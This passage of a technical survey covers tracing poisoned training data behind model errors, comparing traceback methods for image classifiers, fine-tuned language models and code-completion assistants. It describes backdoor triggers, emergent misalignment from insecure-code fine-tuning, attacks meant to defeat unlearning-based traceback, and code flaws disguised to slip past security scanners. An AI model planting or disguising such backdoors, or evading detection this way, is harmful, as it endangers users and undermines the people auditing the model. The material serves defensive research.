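| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
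| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 600,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

The lowest precision in the two tables, 98.4%, is arguably the most impressive, since the system had to pick five poisoned images out of 50,000. With so few poisoned images, the average recall doesn't show how complete a single investigation is. Missing one image out of five lowers recall to 80%, so an average of 96.8% means that the system misses at least one image in up to 16% of cases and finds all five in the rest.

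These times are for a machine with one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Clustering took 83% of the time on VGGFace, the slowest test, and sharing the work among five machines cut that test from 209 minutes to about 50. Influence functions, by comparison, had not finished on ImageNet after 15 days on four such cards.

### Why some poisoned samples escape

Recall is lower for the clean-label attacks and the physical backdoor than for the other dirty-label attacks. Shan and colleagues suspected that the missed samples had contributed little to the error. For example, a photograph of real glasses is a less exact trigger than a square pasted in by software, and some photographs may have almost no effect on the model.

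They tested this by rerunning the physical backdoor attack without the poisoned samples the system had missed. The attack success rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points on average, compared with 1.02 points when they left out a random set of poisoned samples of the same size. The missed samples therefore mattered much less than typical ones. However, the sets were tiny, since 10% of 762 photographs is 76, and the system misses 2.9% of those, or about two.

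The evidence for clean-label attacks is less direct. Shan and colleagues let the Bullseye Polytope attacker make larger changes to each poisoned picture, raising the limit from 1% to 9% of the range of pixel values. The attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 97.6%, and recall from 94.9% to 99.4%. This fits the idea that stronger poison is easier to find. But larger changes might also make poisoned pictures stand out more from clean ones, which would raise recall even if every sample had already been effective.

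Missed samples can still do harm. In the physical-backdoor test, the other 97% of the poison stayed in the training set, so the result doesn't show what the missed samples would do by themselves. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that undiscovered poison can bring a trigger back even when the owner removes all the identified poison and retrains the model from scratch. On ImageNet, a recall of 99.1% leaves more than 1,100 poisoned images in the training set. An investigator who only wants to identify the main supplier of the poison can probably tolerate that, but a company that plans to retrain on the remaining data should check for the backdoor again.

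### Comparison with adapted defenses

Shan and colleagues also tried turning four existing defenses into traceback tools. For attacks with a trigger, they used Spectral Signature, which looks for samples whose features vary unusually, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. They then searched the training data for samples that activate the network much as the reconstructed trigger does. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

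| Attack and dataset | Spectral Signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 98.7% / 96.6% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 96.0% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 97.2% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 93.1% / 89.8% | 94.8% / 97.4% |
| Physical backdoor, Wenger Face | 43.2% / 67.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 2.1% / 15.1% | 0% / 0% |

Neural Cleanse and Spectral Signature both do well on triggers that the attacker adds to pictures with software. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in the other two cases. On the malware backdoor, Spectral Signature found about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned files and wrongly flagged about 42,000 others, a precision of 2.1%.

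For the attacks without a trigger, they used Deep k-NN, which compares each sample with its nearest neighbors in feature space, and L2-norm, which looks for samples far from the rest.

| Attack and dataset | Deep k-NN | L2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% / 74.3% | 34.5% / 78.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 57.9% / 79.6% | 53.4% / 72.4% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% / 53.9% | 52.1% / 42.8% |
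| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 53.5% / 47.2% | 51.3% / 44.3% |

These results are better than random guessing, although Shan and colleagues describe them as similar to it. Flagging samples at random would give a precision of 0.01% for Bullseye Polytope and 1% for Witches' Brew. Still, in most of these tests around half or more of the flagged samples are innocent, which is far too many for traceback.

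Clustering and unlearning beat all four adapted defenses on every attack. Part of the advantage comes from extra information, since none of those defenses tests the data it flags against the observed error. The comparison shows how much that test helps, but it doesn't show that gradients are a better basis for clustering than other descriptions of a sample. Shan and colleagues leave the choice of description to future work.

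### What the results depend on

The dirty-label tests use a poisoning rate of 10%, following the papers that introduced the attacks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so 5,000 poisoned images with the same label make up about half of everything the model puts in that class. A split into two clusters should find such a large group easily. At a rate of 1%, the poison would be about one image in eleven. Shan and colleagues also tried higher rates, up to 50%, and precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. They report no dirty-label tests below 10%, although the clean-label results suggest that a small share of poison doesn't defeat the system by itself.

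The system also needs every training sample, both to compute the gradients and to keep the rest of the model's behavior stable during unlearning. Each test involves more training on the full dataset, so the amount of computation grows with both the dataset's size and the number of rounds.

The most delicate requirement is that the clusters separate. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, a paper on tracing poison to its owner when several parties train a model together, worked out what happens when they don't. Let $q$ be the probability that the poisoned model gives to the attacker's answer, and let $s$ be the share of the poison that is in the cluster. If the trigger never occurs in clean data and the model fits its training data exactly, unlearning the cluster changes that probability to

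$$(1-s)\,q + \frac{s}{C}.$$

With ten classes and $q$ close to 1, unlearning half of the poison lowers the probability to 55% and raises the loss from about 0 to 0.60. The system would detect this increase and continue to treat the cluster as possibly poisoned.

Approximate unlearning works here because it differs from actually removing the data, which would do worse. Rose and colleagues prove that if a model can fit the clean and the poisoned data at the same time, the best model is the same whatever the proportions, as long as some of each remains. A model retrained without half of the poison would therefore make the same mistake with the same confidence. The loss would not rise, so the system would wrongly clear 2,500 poisoned images. The uniform label prevents this because the poisoned samples stay in training and now teach the model that the trigger means nothing.

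Clustering and unlearning fails when both clusters contain enough poison to raise the loss, because the system can't clear either of them. It then stops too early and flags many clean samples or, if this happens in the first round, wrongly concludes that there was no poisoning.

Small changes in the loss are a problem too. If a cluster contains 1% of the poison, the formula gives a rise of only about 0.01. Rose and colleagues found that unlearning clean data can by itself make the loss on an observed error vary by several orders of magnitude. The clearing rule doesn't allow for this variation, since any rise counts against the cluster. In Shan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the loss hardly varied after unlearning an innocent cluster.

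Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the system and try to confuse the clustering:

- Disguising the poisoned samples as clean ones lowered precision and recall by less than 3.6 points. On VGGFace, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3% while precision stayed at 95.9%.
- Adding 10,000 decoy images on VGGFace lowered the attack success rate to 21.0% and precision to 94.1%.
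- Dividing the poison into two separate groups on VGGFace left the attack success rate at about 98%, with precision and recall still around 97%.
- Combining two triggers in one input left precision and recall above 98.4%.

In the first two cases, the attack lost most of its strength before traceback did. The third case is less reassuring because the attacker gave up almost nothing, though the attacker also gained very little.

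### Independent tests and a newer variant

There is little independent evidence for the method. The code SANDLab released supports only BadNets on CIFAR-10, so anyone checking the other eight results has to rebuild the experiments. The closest outside tests examine parts of the method separately or apply it in a different setting.

Rose and colleagues tested the unlearning step without the clustering. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten data owners, unlearned one owner's data at a time, and ranked the owners by how much the loss on the error changed. They scored the rankings by average precision, where 1 means that every guilty owner comes first. The score against BadNets was 1 with either one or four guilty owners. Against Witches' Brew, it was 0.91 with one and 0.84 with four. With a threshold strict enough to flag almost no innocent owners, unlearning identified 25% of the guilty owners in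 the tests with one and none in the tests with four.

Rose and colleagues then built attacks on the unlearning itself. One adds so much noise to the labels of the poisoned samples that the model is barely confident in the attacker's answer. By the formula above, unlearning then has little effect. If $q$ is 20%, for example, unlearning all the poison only halves it. The score fell to 0.65 with one guilty owner and 0.48 with two. A stronger version lowered it to 0.32 with one guilty owner, close to the 0.29 expected from ranking the ten owners at random. The evasion tests by Shan and colleagues did not include a similar attack. Their full system might not fail as badly, since it forms its own groups instead of taking each owner's data as given.

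Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, ran the whole method, but with 100 participants training a model together, 20 of them malicious. They accused a participant if the method flagged an unusually large share of that participant's samples. On CIFAR-10, this caught all 20 malicious participants under each of three attacks, but also accused 10 to 18 of the 80 honest ones. Some of these false accusations may come from the added rule for accusing participants, and from the large differences between participants' data. Jia and colleagues also report that the method does worse on unbalanced data in ordinary, centralized training.

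*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant for the Bullseye Polytope attack that skips unlearning and so needs less computation. The method takes training images from the class the model wrongly chose, splits their features into two clusters with k-means, and flags the cluster whose center is nearer to the misclassified image. Choosing the nearer cluster makes sense for this attack, which works by placing poison close to its target. The paper reports 99% precision and 95% recall on CIFAR-10.

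These numbers are doubtful for several reasons. In the written explanation, the method flags the nearer cluster, but in the published pseudocode it flags the farther one. The explanation also limits the search to the nearest neighbors of the misclassified picture, 25 of them in the best-performing setup, while in the pseudocode the search covers the whole class. At the stated poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 would contain 5,000 poisoned images, and a method that looks at 25 images can't find 95% of those.

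The poisoned model's low accuracy is also odd. Abomakhleb and colleagues report that its accuracy on clean test images was 36.7% before they removed the poison and 98.2% after retraining. Bullseye Polytope is supposed to change the model's answer on only one picture, and in Shan and colleagues' experiments, a model under the same attack kept an accuracy of 93.0%.

The tests cover one dataset and one network design, at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, at least a thousand times the rate that Shan and colleagues used. They do not compare the variant directly with the original system. Dropping the unlearning also removes the only step that checks whether the flagged samples caused the error. K-means always produces two clusters, one of which is always nearer to the misclassified picture, so this variant would flag training images even when a clean model makes an ordinary mistake.

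## Tracing a language model's output to its fine-tuning data

Influence scores need a single number that describes the model's error. For a road-sign classifier, that number is the loss on the wrong label. A language model's error can be one wrong letter at the end of an otherwise correct paragraph, an insult in the middle of a useful answer, or a tendency that shows only over many conversations. There are several ways to express such errors as a number, and they can lead to different training samples.

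### Choosing what to measure

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, planted a backdoor in models that answer school science questions. One question asks which of two things is alive, (A) a mug or (B) a gorilla. The clean training sample has a correct explanation, that a mug isn't a living thing, followed by the answer B. The poisoned sample has the same explanation followed by the answer A. Apart from a few words in the prompt that set off the backdoor, the two samples differ by one letter.

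A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. For the mug error, the investigator could measure:

- the *response loss*, averaged over all the tokens of the response
- the *explanation loss*, averaged over the explanation only
- the *answer logit*, the raw score of the wrong letter
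- the *answer margin*, the wrong letter's score minus the highest score among the other choices

Response loss is the common default, since fine-tuning minimizes it too. For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Its gradient is therefore the average of $n$ token gradients. In a response of 30 tokens, the wrong letter supplies only one term, and probably a small one because, as with a classifier, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model is 95% sure of the letter and 50% sure of a typical word in the explanation, the slopes of the loss in their logits are 0.05 and 0.5. The training samples that best match this average are likely to be those with similar explanations, poisoned or not. The answer logit leaves out the explanation, and its slope doesn't shrink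 as the model becomes more confident.

Li and colleagues checked this in a test without any trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, after changing the final answer letter to a wrong one in 500 of them and swapping in an explanation from a different question in another 500. For finding the wrong letters, answer logit and answer margin gave AUPRC values of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the influence score, while explanation loss gave 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the swapped explanations, where simple gradient similarity reached 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with answer margin. An investigator should therefore measure the part of the text that is wrong.

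Two samples can have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to the error. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and structured data. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine similarity near 0.4 (1 means the same direction), compared with near zero for gradients from the same benchmark in dissimilar formats. None of these samples were poisoned, but the result suggests that during traceback, the gradient of a wrong multiple-choice answer may resemble those of thousands of clean samples simply because they are multiple-choice too.

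### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* presents Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), a method that works with *hidden states*, the vectors of activations that the network computes for each token at each layer. A parameter gradient describes how the weights would have to change to make a response more likely. RepT instead uses a gradient that describes how the hidden states would have to change.

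1. Choose a layer. On a small set of example prompts, compare each layer's hidden states with those of the layer before, and take the layer where the two are least alike. The reasoning is that this layer's hidden states carry the most information about the task. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
2. Save the hidden state of the prompt's final token at that layer. This token can draw on everything before it, so its hidden state serves as a summary of the prompt.
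3. Compute the loss on the response, differentiate it with respect to the hidden states at that layer, and save the gradient for the first token of the response.
4. Join the two vectors into one signature. Do this for the observed error and for every training sample, then rank the samples by how closely their signatures match the error's.

With $H$ for the saved hidden state, $g$ for the saved gradient and $h$ for the two joined together, the score for a training sample and an error (marked with a prime) is

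$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{H\cdot H' + g\cdot g'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

The score adds the similarity of the prompts to the similarity of the gradients. The formula doesn't put the two parts on the same scale, so longer vectors count for more. Still, the combination did better than either part alone when the researchers tested them on a set of harmful samples.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, each sample's signature takes 14 KB, so 5,000 samples take 70 MB. The savings are largest when fine-tuning has changed every parameter. In that case, RepT took 26 minutes on one Nvidia H100, compared with 140 hours for LESS. LESS compares the directions of parameter gradients and adjusts them for the optimizer.

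The backdoor test uses the "TY" prefix as its trigger. The 5,000 samples come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses, and the 250 poisoned ones have the insult "You are stupid!" in the response. After fine-tuning, each of three models showed the planted behavior on more than 99% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger. The table gives the AUPRC for RepT and three parameter-gradient methods. One of these, TracIn, multiplies a sample's gradient by the error's gradient at several checkpoints and adds up the results.

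| Model | RepT | LESS | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

A random ranking would score about 0.05, so the parameter-gradient methods found almost nothing. On average, at least 99.7% of the 250 samples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned.

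The researchers attribute the poor results of parameter gradients to the similarity of the clean and poisoned samples and to the length of the responses. Because a sample's gradient is an average over its tokens, short responses tend to have larger gradients, and scores that multiply gradients rank them high regardless of content. Parameter gradients did better when the poisoned samples were about a different subject from the clean ones. LESS scored 0.59 to 0.73 at finding overtly harmful instructions, and influence functions scored 0.52 to 0.66 at finding samples that wrongly gave "Na" as the symbol for silver. RepT scored at least 0.93 in every test.

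RepT can also compare the gradients of individual tokens. When a model wrongly answered that element 47 is Na, this comparison picked out the "Na" in training sentences about Roman coins and other uses of silver. That makes it easier to check why a sample ranked high.

The "TY" backdoor is easy to trace, though. Every poisoned prompt starts with the same unusual token and no clean prompt does, so the hidden state alone may separate them. Anyone who noticed the prefix could find all 250 samples with a text search. The paper also reports a single figure for each model, without showing how much it varies across repeated training runs.

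RepT is also limited by where it takes its gradient. At a network's last layer, the hidden state at one position affects only the prediction of the next token. If RepT uses that layer, the gradient part of its signature covers only the start of the response, so a wrong letter at the end of a correct explanation would not affect it. An investigator could take the gradient at the wrong token instead, but the paper doesn't test this.

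### Two correct scores can disagree

The usual explanation for disagreement between influence scores is that some of them are poor approximations. Li and colleagues argue that the scores often answer different what-if questions, so they would disagree even if everyone computed them exactly. They define the influence of training sample $k$ on an error $q$ as

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\big].$$

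Here $B$ is the measured behavior, $\theta$ the model's actual parameters, and $\theta_k$ the parameters it would have had if something about sample $k$ had been different. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in training. The formula has a definite value only once the investigator specifies what to measure, what to change about the sample, and how the model would respond to the change.

Leave-one-out removes the sample and retrains the model. Influence functions give the sample a tiny extra weight and let the model settle at a new minimum. Gradient similarity adds one training step on the sample to the finished model. TracIn adds up the effects of such steps throughout training.

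To separate these differences from approximation errors, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could compute the effects exactly or almost exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing only the measured quantity, from the loss to the logit, gave rankings with a $\tau$ of just 0.41. Ranking by the effect of one training step and ranking by the response that influence functions assume gave a $\tau$ of 0.04. A more accurate approximation can't settle such a disagreement, so the investigator has to decide which effect to measure for the incident at hand.

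### A backdoor that needs two conditions

Li and colleagues then built a harder backdoor for three language models. Each prompt starts by naming either a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set", and some prompts end with a note that a "calibration protocol" is active. The backdoor is meant to make the model give the wrong answer only when the note appears in a Review Set prompt. Each phrase also includes the name of one of four Greek letters, which varies so that the model can't rely on one fixed string.

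The training set has 5,000 samples. In 500, both conditions hold and the answer is wrong. Another 500 have the note in a Practice Set prompt but keep the right answer, and the remaining 4,000 have no note. The benign samples with the note matter because a method that only finds the trigger will flag them too.

The backdoor worked on 80.9% of triggered test prompts for Qwen3-8B and 82.7% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 49.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the 500 poisoned samples, averaged over three training runs.

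| Score and measured behavior | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |
| TracIn, answer margin | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.363 |
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0.448 |
| Gradient similarity, answer margin | 0.180 | 0.296 | 0.387 |
| Gradient similarity, response loss | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.121 |
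| Similarity of hidden states | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.626 |
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

LESS and TRAK, another method that compares gradients, did about as well as gradient similarity. No method scored above 0.108 with explanation loss, which makes sense because the explanations in the poisoned samples are correct.

TracIn's lead on Qwen and Gemma may come partly from its use of earlier checkpoints, where poisoned samples still have large gradients. This can't fully explain the lead, because LESS normally combines several checkpoints too, and the lead almost disappears on Llama. Llama also learned the backdoor less well, so there was less of an effect to trace.

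Comparing hidden states gave the best result on Llama, but its results varied widely between training runs, by ±0.24 on Llama and ±0.28 on Qwen. An investigator has only one model to examine, so they can't rely on getting the average result. The comparison also doesn't use the response. Of the 500 samples it ranked highest on Qwen, 21% were benign samples with the trigger note, twice as many as random selection would include. With TracIn and answer logit, the figure was 0.1%.

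These experiments did not include RepT, although three of the four researchers who ran them also developed it. The closest evidence is the test with wrong letters and no trigger, where weighting the similarity of hidden states by signals from both the training answer and the measured answer raised AUPRC from 0.100 to 0.984. At the last layer, the best version reached only 0.557. A method based on hidden states might therefore handle the two-condition backdoor if it included the wrong letter, but RepT's perfect scores on "TY" don't show that it would.

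To test whether the samples they had found caused the behavior, Li and colleagues removed the top 500 from Qwen's training set and retrained the model. TracIn with answer logit had found 84% of the poisoned samples, and removing its top 500 lowered the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing all 500 poisoned samples lowered it to 5.0%. TracIn with answer margin had found only 75% of the poisoned samples, but removing its top 500 still lowered the rate to 5.1%, because the roughly 125 poisoned samples left were too few to maintain the backdoor.

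The same test also suggests that a single retraining run can be misleading. LESS with response loss found only 11% of the poison, about as much as a random choice would. Yet after the samples it picked were removed, the attack success rate fell to an average of 62%, with a spread of ±29 points, compared with 81% after random samples were removed. The drop was probably due to chance variation in retraining, but someone who had retrained only once might have taken it as proof that LESS had found the right samples.

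The prompt and response the investigator enters matter as much as the choice of attribution score. TracIn's AUPRC on Qwen was 0.872 with the triggered prompt and the wrong answer. It fell to 0.308 without the trigger note in the prompt, and to 0.061, worse than random, with the triggered prompt and the correct answer. An investigator who shortens or tidies the prompt before the search may delete the trigger without knowing it.

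### Tracing lost safety behavior

Some errors have no trigger and no single wrong token. For example, a model that used to refuse dangerous requests may start to comply after fine-tuning, even when the data looks harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of unsafe responses and looks for fine-tuning samples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the responses.

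Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes this affordable for large datasets. In each linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens of products between two vectors, one for the layer's input and one for the gradient at its output. The method shrinks both vectors with random matrices to 32 numbers each, so the layer's gradient becomes a 32×32 matrix. It then approximates this matrix by a single product $uv^{\top}$ and stores only $u$ and $v$, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two samples is

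$$\sum_{\ell}(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the linear layers in the last four blocks of the network. The method skips the Hessian because it only needs a ranking. Processing 939,343 samples with a small model took about an hour on eight H100 cards.

Reddy and colleagues first tested it on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both fine-tuned on code with security flaws. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, then scored each of 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by its average similarity to those answers.

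The ROC-AUC is the probability that a random insecure sample outranks a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. After the insecure-code training, it was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen, up from 0.431 and 0.552 before.

These figures aren't comparable with AUPRC, and they look better than they would in an investigation. Half of the samples here were insecure. If the scores of the secure and insecure samples follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that catches half of the insecure samples would also flag about 6% of the secure ones with Mistral and 35% with Qwen. In a training set with 5% insecure code, that cutoff's precision would be about 31% with Mistral and 7% with Qwen.

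The comparison also differs from a real traceback because the secure samples came from a separate dataset that these models hadn't been trained on. Part of the difference in scores could reflect whether a sample was in the training data.

The scores also depend on which model wrote the answers being traced. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually ranked above insecure code. Mistral's ROC-AUC fell only to 0.832 when it processed Qwen's answers. It is safer to compute scores with the model that made the error, using its own output.

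### Ordinary data that does harm

In the larger experiment in *Follow the Gradient*, no attacker poisoned the training data. Reddy and colleagues scored the samples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses from another collection. They removed the 20% of samples with the highest scores and fine-tuned each of three small models three times on the rest. The table shows how often an attack that adds an optimized string to harmful requests got an unsafe answer.

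| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% removed by a language model judging content | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

So the ranking does find data that weakens safety, which a judge that reads the samples mostly fails to find. But the removed 20% is about 188,000 samples, and precision and recall can't be calculated without a list of which ones weaken safety. Some are plain refusals of dangerous requests, which presumably teach the model to be safe. Their high scores may reflect a shared topic. When the researchers removed 40% of the data, the rate for Llama rose back to 39.0%.

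Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found a similarly spread-out effect in a dataset consisting entirely of bad career advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 samples, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the samples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They retrained 12 times for each comparison. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

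By contrast, removing 10% of the training data in the two-condition backdoor reduced the attack success rate from 81% to 5%. It is reasonable to suspect planted poison when a small set of samples accounts for nearly all of a behavior, but if removing a large share of the data only partly reduces the behavior, there may be no particular samples responsible.

This is only a rough guide, because an attacker could also supply thousands of samples of bad advice. Influence scores can't be used to determine anyone's intentions. Clarke and colleagues found that clean samples can help a model learn a trigger, so high influence doesn't prove that a sample is poisoned either.

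### Why the reported accuracies are so far apart

RepT's score of 1.000, the 0.1 to 0.9 in Li and colleagues' table, and the 0.604 and 0.865 for insecure code come from very different tests. Random guessing would score 0.05 on the first, 0.10 on the second and 0.50 on the third.

The trigger explains much of the gap between the two backdoor tests. "TY" appears in every poisoned prompt and nowhere else, which helps any method that compares prompts. In the science questions, the trigger note also appears in 500 benign samples, so only the combination of the note and a Review Set prompt distinguishes the poisoned samples. The insecure code has no trigger, and the errors are about other subjects, so the similarity between a training sample and an error has to come from something less visible.

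Some methods have more trouble than others when poisoned samples resemble clean ones. The "TY" samples keep most of an ordinary response and add an insult. The poisoned science answers change one letter, which makes them hard to find with response loss but not with a measure that isolates that letter. The insecure and secure code samples are deliberately similar.

The near-random scores for parameter gradients on "TY" are also weaker evidence against those methods than they seem, because the comparison used loss over the whole response. Nobody has reported how TracIn scores on "TY" with a measure limited to the insult. On the science questions, narrowing the measure from the whole response to the letter raised TracIn's AUPRC on Gemma from 0.246 to 0.855.

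How much confidence each figure deserves depends partly on whether training was repeated. Li and colleagues trained three times and found swings that a single run would not have shown. RepT's figures were not checked this way, although its perfect scores on three different models are unlikely to be luck. The insecure-code results come from one fine-tuned model per family, and the two families differed so much that results for a third are hard to predict.

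### What an investigator should choose

| The error | What to measure | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt with an odd token produces an unusual response | The response, as the model wrote it | RepT |
| One wrong answer after a correct explanation | The logit of the wrong token | TracIn with saved checkpoints |
| A wrong explanation before a correct answer | Loss on the explanation only | Gradient similarity |
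| Harmful behavior across many topics | Many responses, weighted by how harmful they are | Gradient similarity or influence functions |
| A slant on one kind of task, without a trigger | The probability of the phrase that keeps recurring | No tested method |

For harmful behavior across many topics, one bad response is a poor starting point because most of its gradient reflects its format and subject. Paulo and colleagues instead collected ten responses to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. They then combined the responses roughly as

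$$\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y_j\mid x),$$

where $s_j$ is the score of response $y_j$ and $\bar s$ is the average score for that question. Good and bad responses get opposite signs, so whatever they have in common, such as being written in English or giving advice, largely cancels out.

In the last case in the table, the investigator may first need to find out what the model is doing. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks that insert a name, sentence or kind of content into a model's responses across one whole task, such as writing verse. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original model it was tuned from, picks out the tasks on which their predictions differ most, and then looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. It doesn't need the training data or identify poisoned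 samples, but it gives the investigator a specific phrase to trace.

Any score needs to be compared with a ranking that ignores the error. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that gradient-based scores detected planted backdoors no better than ranking samples by the size of their gradients or by the similarity of their representations. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded attempts, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone matched or beat the best error-specific score in two of three runs. If a score's ranking largely agrees with the ranking by gradient size, the score probably reflects which samples have large gradients, such as those with short responses. TracIn with answer logit passes this check on the science questions, where gradient size alone scored between 0.115 and 0.130.

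No combination of score and measured behavior works best in every case, so a trial run is worthwhile. The investigator can take the company's clean data, plant a few hundred samples that would produce a similar error, and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on the result. Because the investigator knows which of these samples are poisoned, they can calculate the AUPRC of each combination and use the best one on the real model. The trial should include benign samples with the suspected trigger and at least three training runs.

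## Tracing a malicious code completion

Suppose a company fine-tunes a code assistant on Python files from public repositories. A programmer starts a function that shows an "add user" page, and the assistant completes it with code that opens the page's HTML file and fills it in by calling the template library Jinja2 directly. The code works, but it skips the step that makes special characters harmless, so if a visitor enters a script as a username, other visitors' browsers may run it. Flask, the web framework the programmer is using, has a function that does the same job safely. An investigator has the prompt, the unsafe completion and the fine-tuning files, and wants to find which files led the assistant to write the unsafe code.

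### Why the usual searches struggle

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite this flaw so that security scanners would miss it. One version loads Jinja2 under another name. Another stores the library's name in encoded form and decodes it when the program runs, so a text search for "jinja2" finds nothing. Earlier attacks hide the unsafe code in comments or plant several copies with random words in place of a key term.

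The investigator could search for the prompt instead. The usual trigger in these experiments is a fixed comment line, and searching for that line would probably find most of the poisoned files. The search helps much less if the trigger is ordinary code, such as the line that imports Flask's safe function. The prompt may also contain no trigger. One of Yan and colleagues' poisoned models, trained with a code trigger, wrote the unsafe call in 80 of 400 completions of trigger-free prompts.

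Searching by meaning is harder to fool, but code search models still depend heavily on wording. *CLARC* (2026), a code search benchmark, found that their performance drops sharply when variable and function names are replaced with neutral or random ones.

Gradient scores have the same problem here as with the wrong answer letter, since the unsafe call is only a few tokens in a long file. They also favor samples in a similar format. Kim and colleagues found that lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the training samples LESS selected for a multiple-choice test as in the pool it chose from. If the same is true of code, which they didn't test, a gradient score could rank clean files that look like the completion above poisoned files that contain the same flaw in a different form.

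### How CodeTracer works

CodeTracer, published in July 2026, compares the behavior of the reported completion with that of the code in the fine-tuning files. It does not need the model that produced the completion.

In the first stage, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the completion and writes a structured description of the unsafe behavior, called a *fingerprint*. For the "add user" page, the model labels the problem unsafe template rendering and reduces the code to a general pattern of building a template from untrusted input and then rendering it. The fingerprint also includes a plain-language explanation of the danger, other ways to write the same pattern, typical disguises such as renamed libraries and indirect input, and the unsafe lines from the completion.

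The second stage narrows the search. CodeTracer splits every training file into its functions and uses UniXcoder, a model trained on code, to turn each function into a vector. It does the same with the unsafe lines from the fingerprint. A file's score is that of its best-matching function:

$$s(d) = \max_i \; \cos\big(e(c),\, e(d_i)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the unsafe code, $d_i$ is the $i$-th function in file $d$, and $e$ maps a piece of code to its vector. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. Suppose a poisoned file contains ten ordinary functions and one that renders a profile page through a disguised Jinja2 call. The ordinary functions don't lower the file's score, so CodeTracer is likely to keep it. CodeTracer may also keep a clean file that renders a profile page with Flask's safe function, because the two functions do nearly the same job.

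In the third stage, the language model compares the fingerprint with one candidate at a time and outputs yes or no for whether the candidate implements the same unsafe behavior. It should output yes for the poisoned file, because the disguised call is a variant of the general pattern, and no for the clean file, which contains the safe function. CodeTracer flags every file that gets a yes.

### Precision and recall

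The tests cover three flaws that Yan and colleagues had planted in a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. The first is the unsafe template. The second is a web request that doesn't check the server's certificate, which lets an eavesdropper pose as the server. The third is a server that accepts connections from every network instead of only an internal one.

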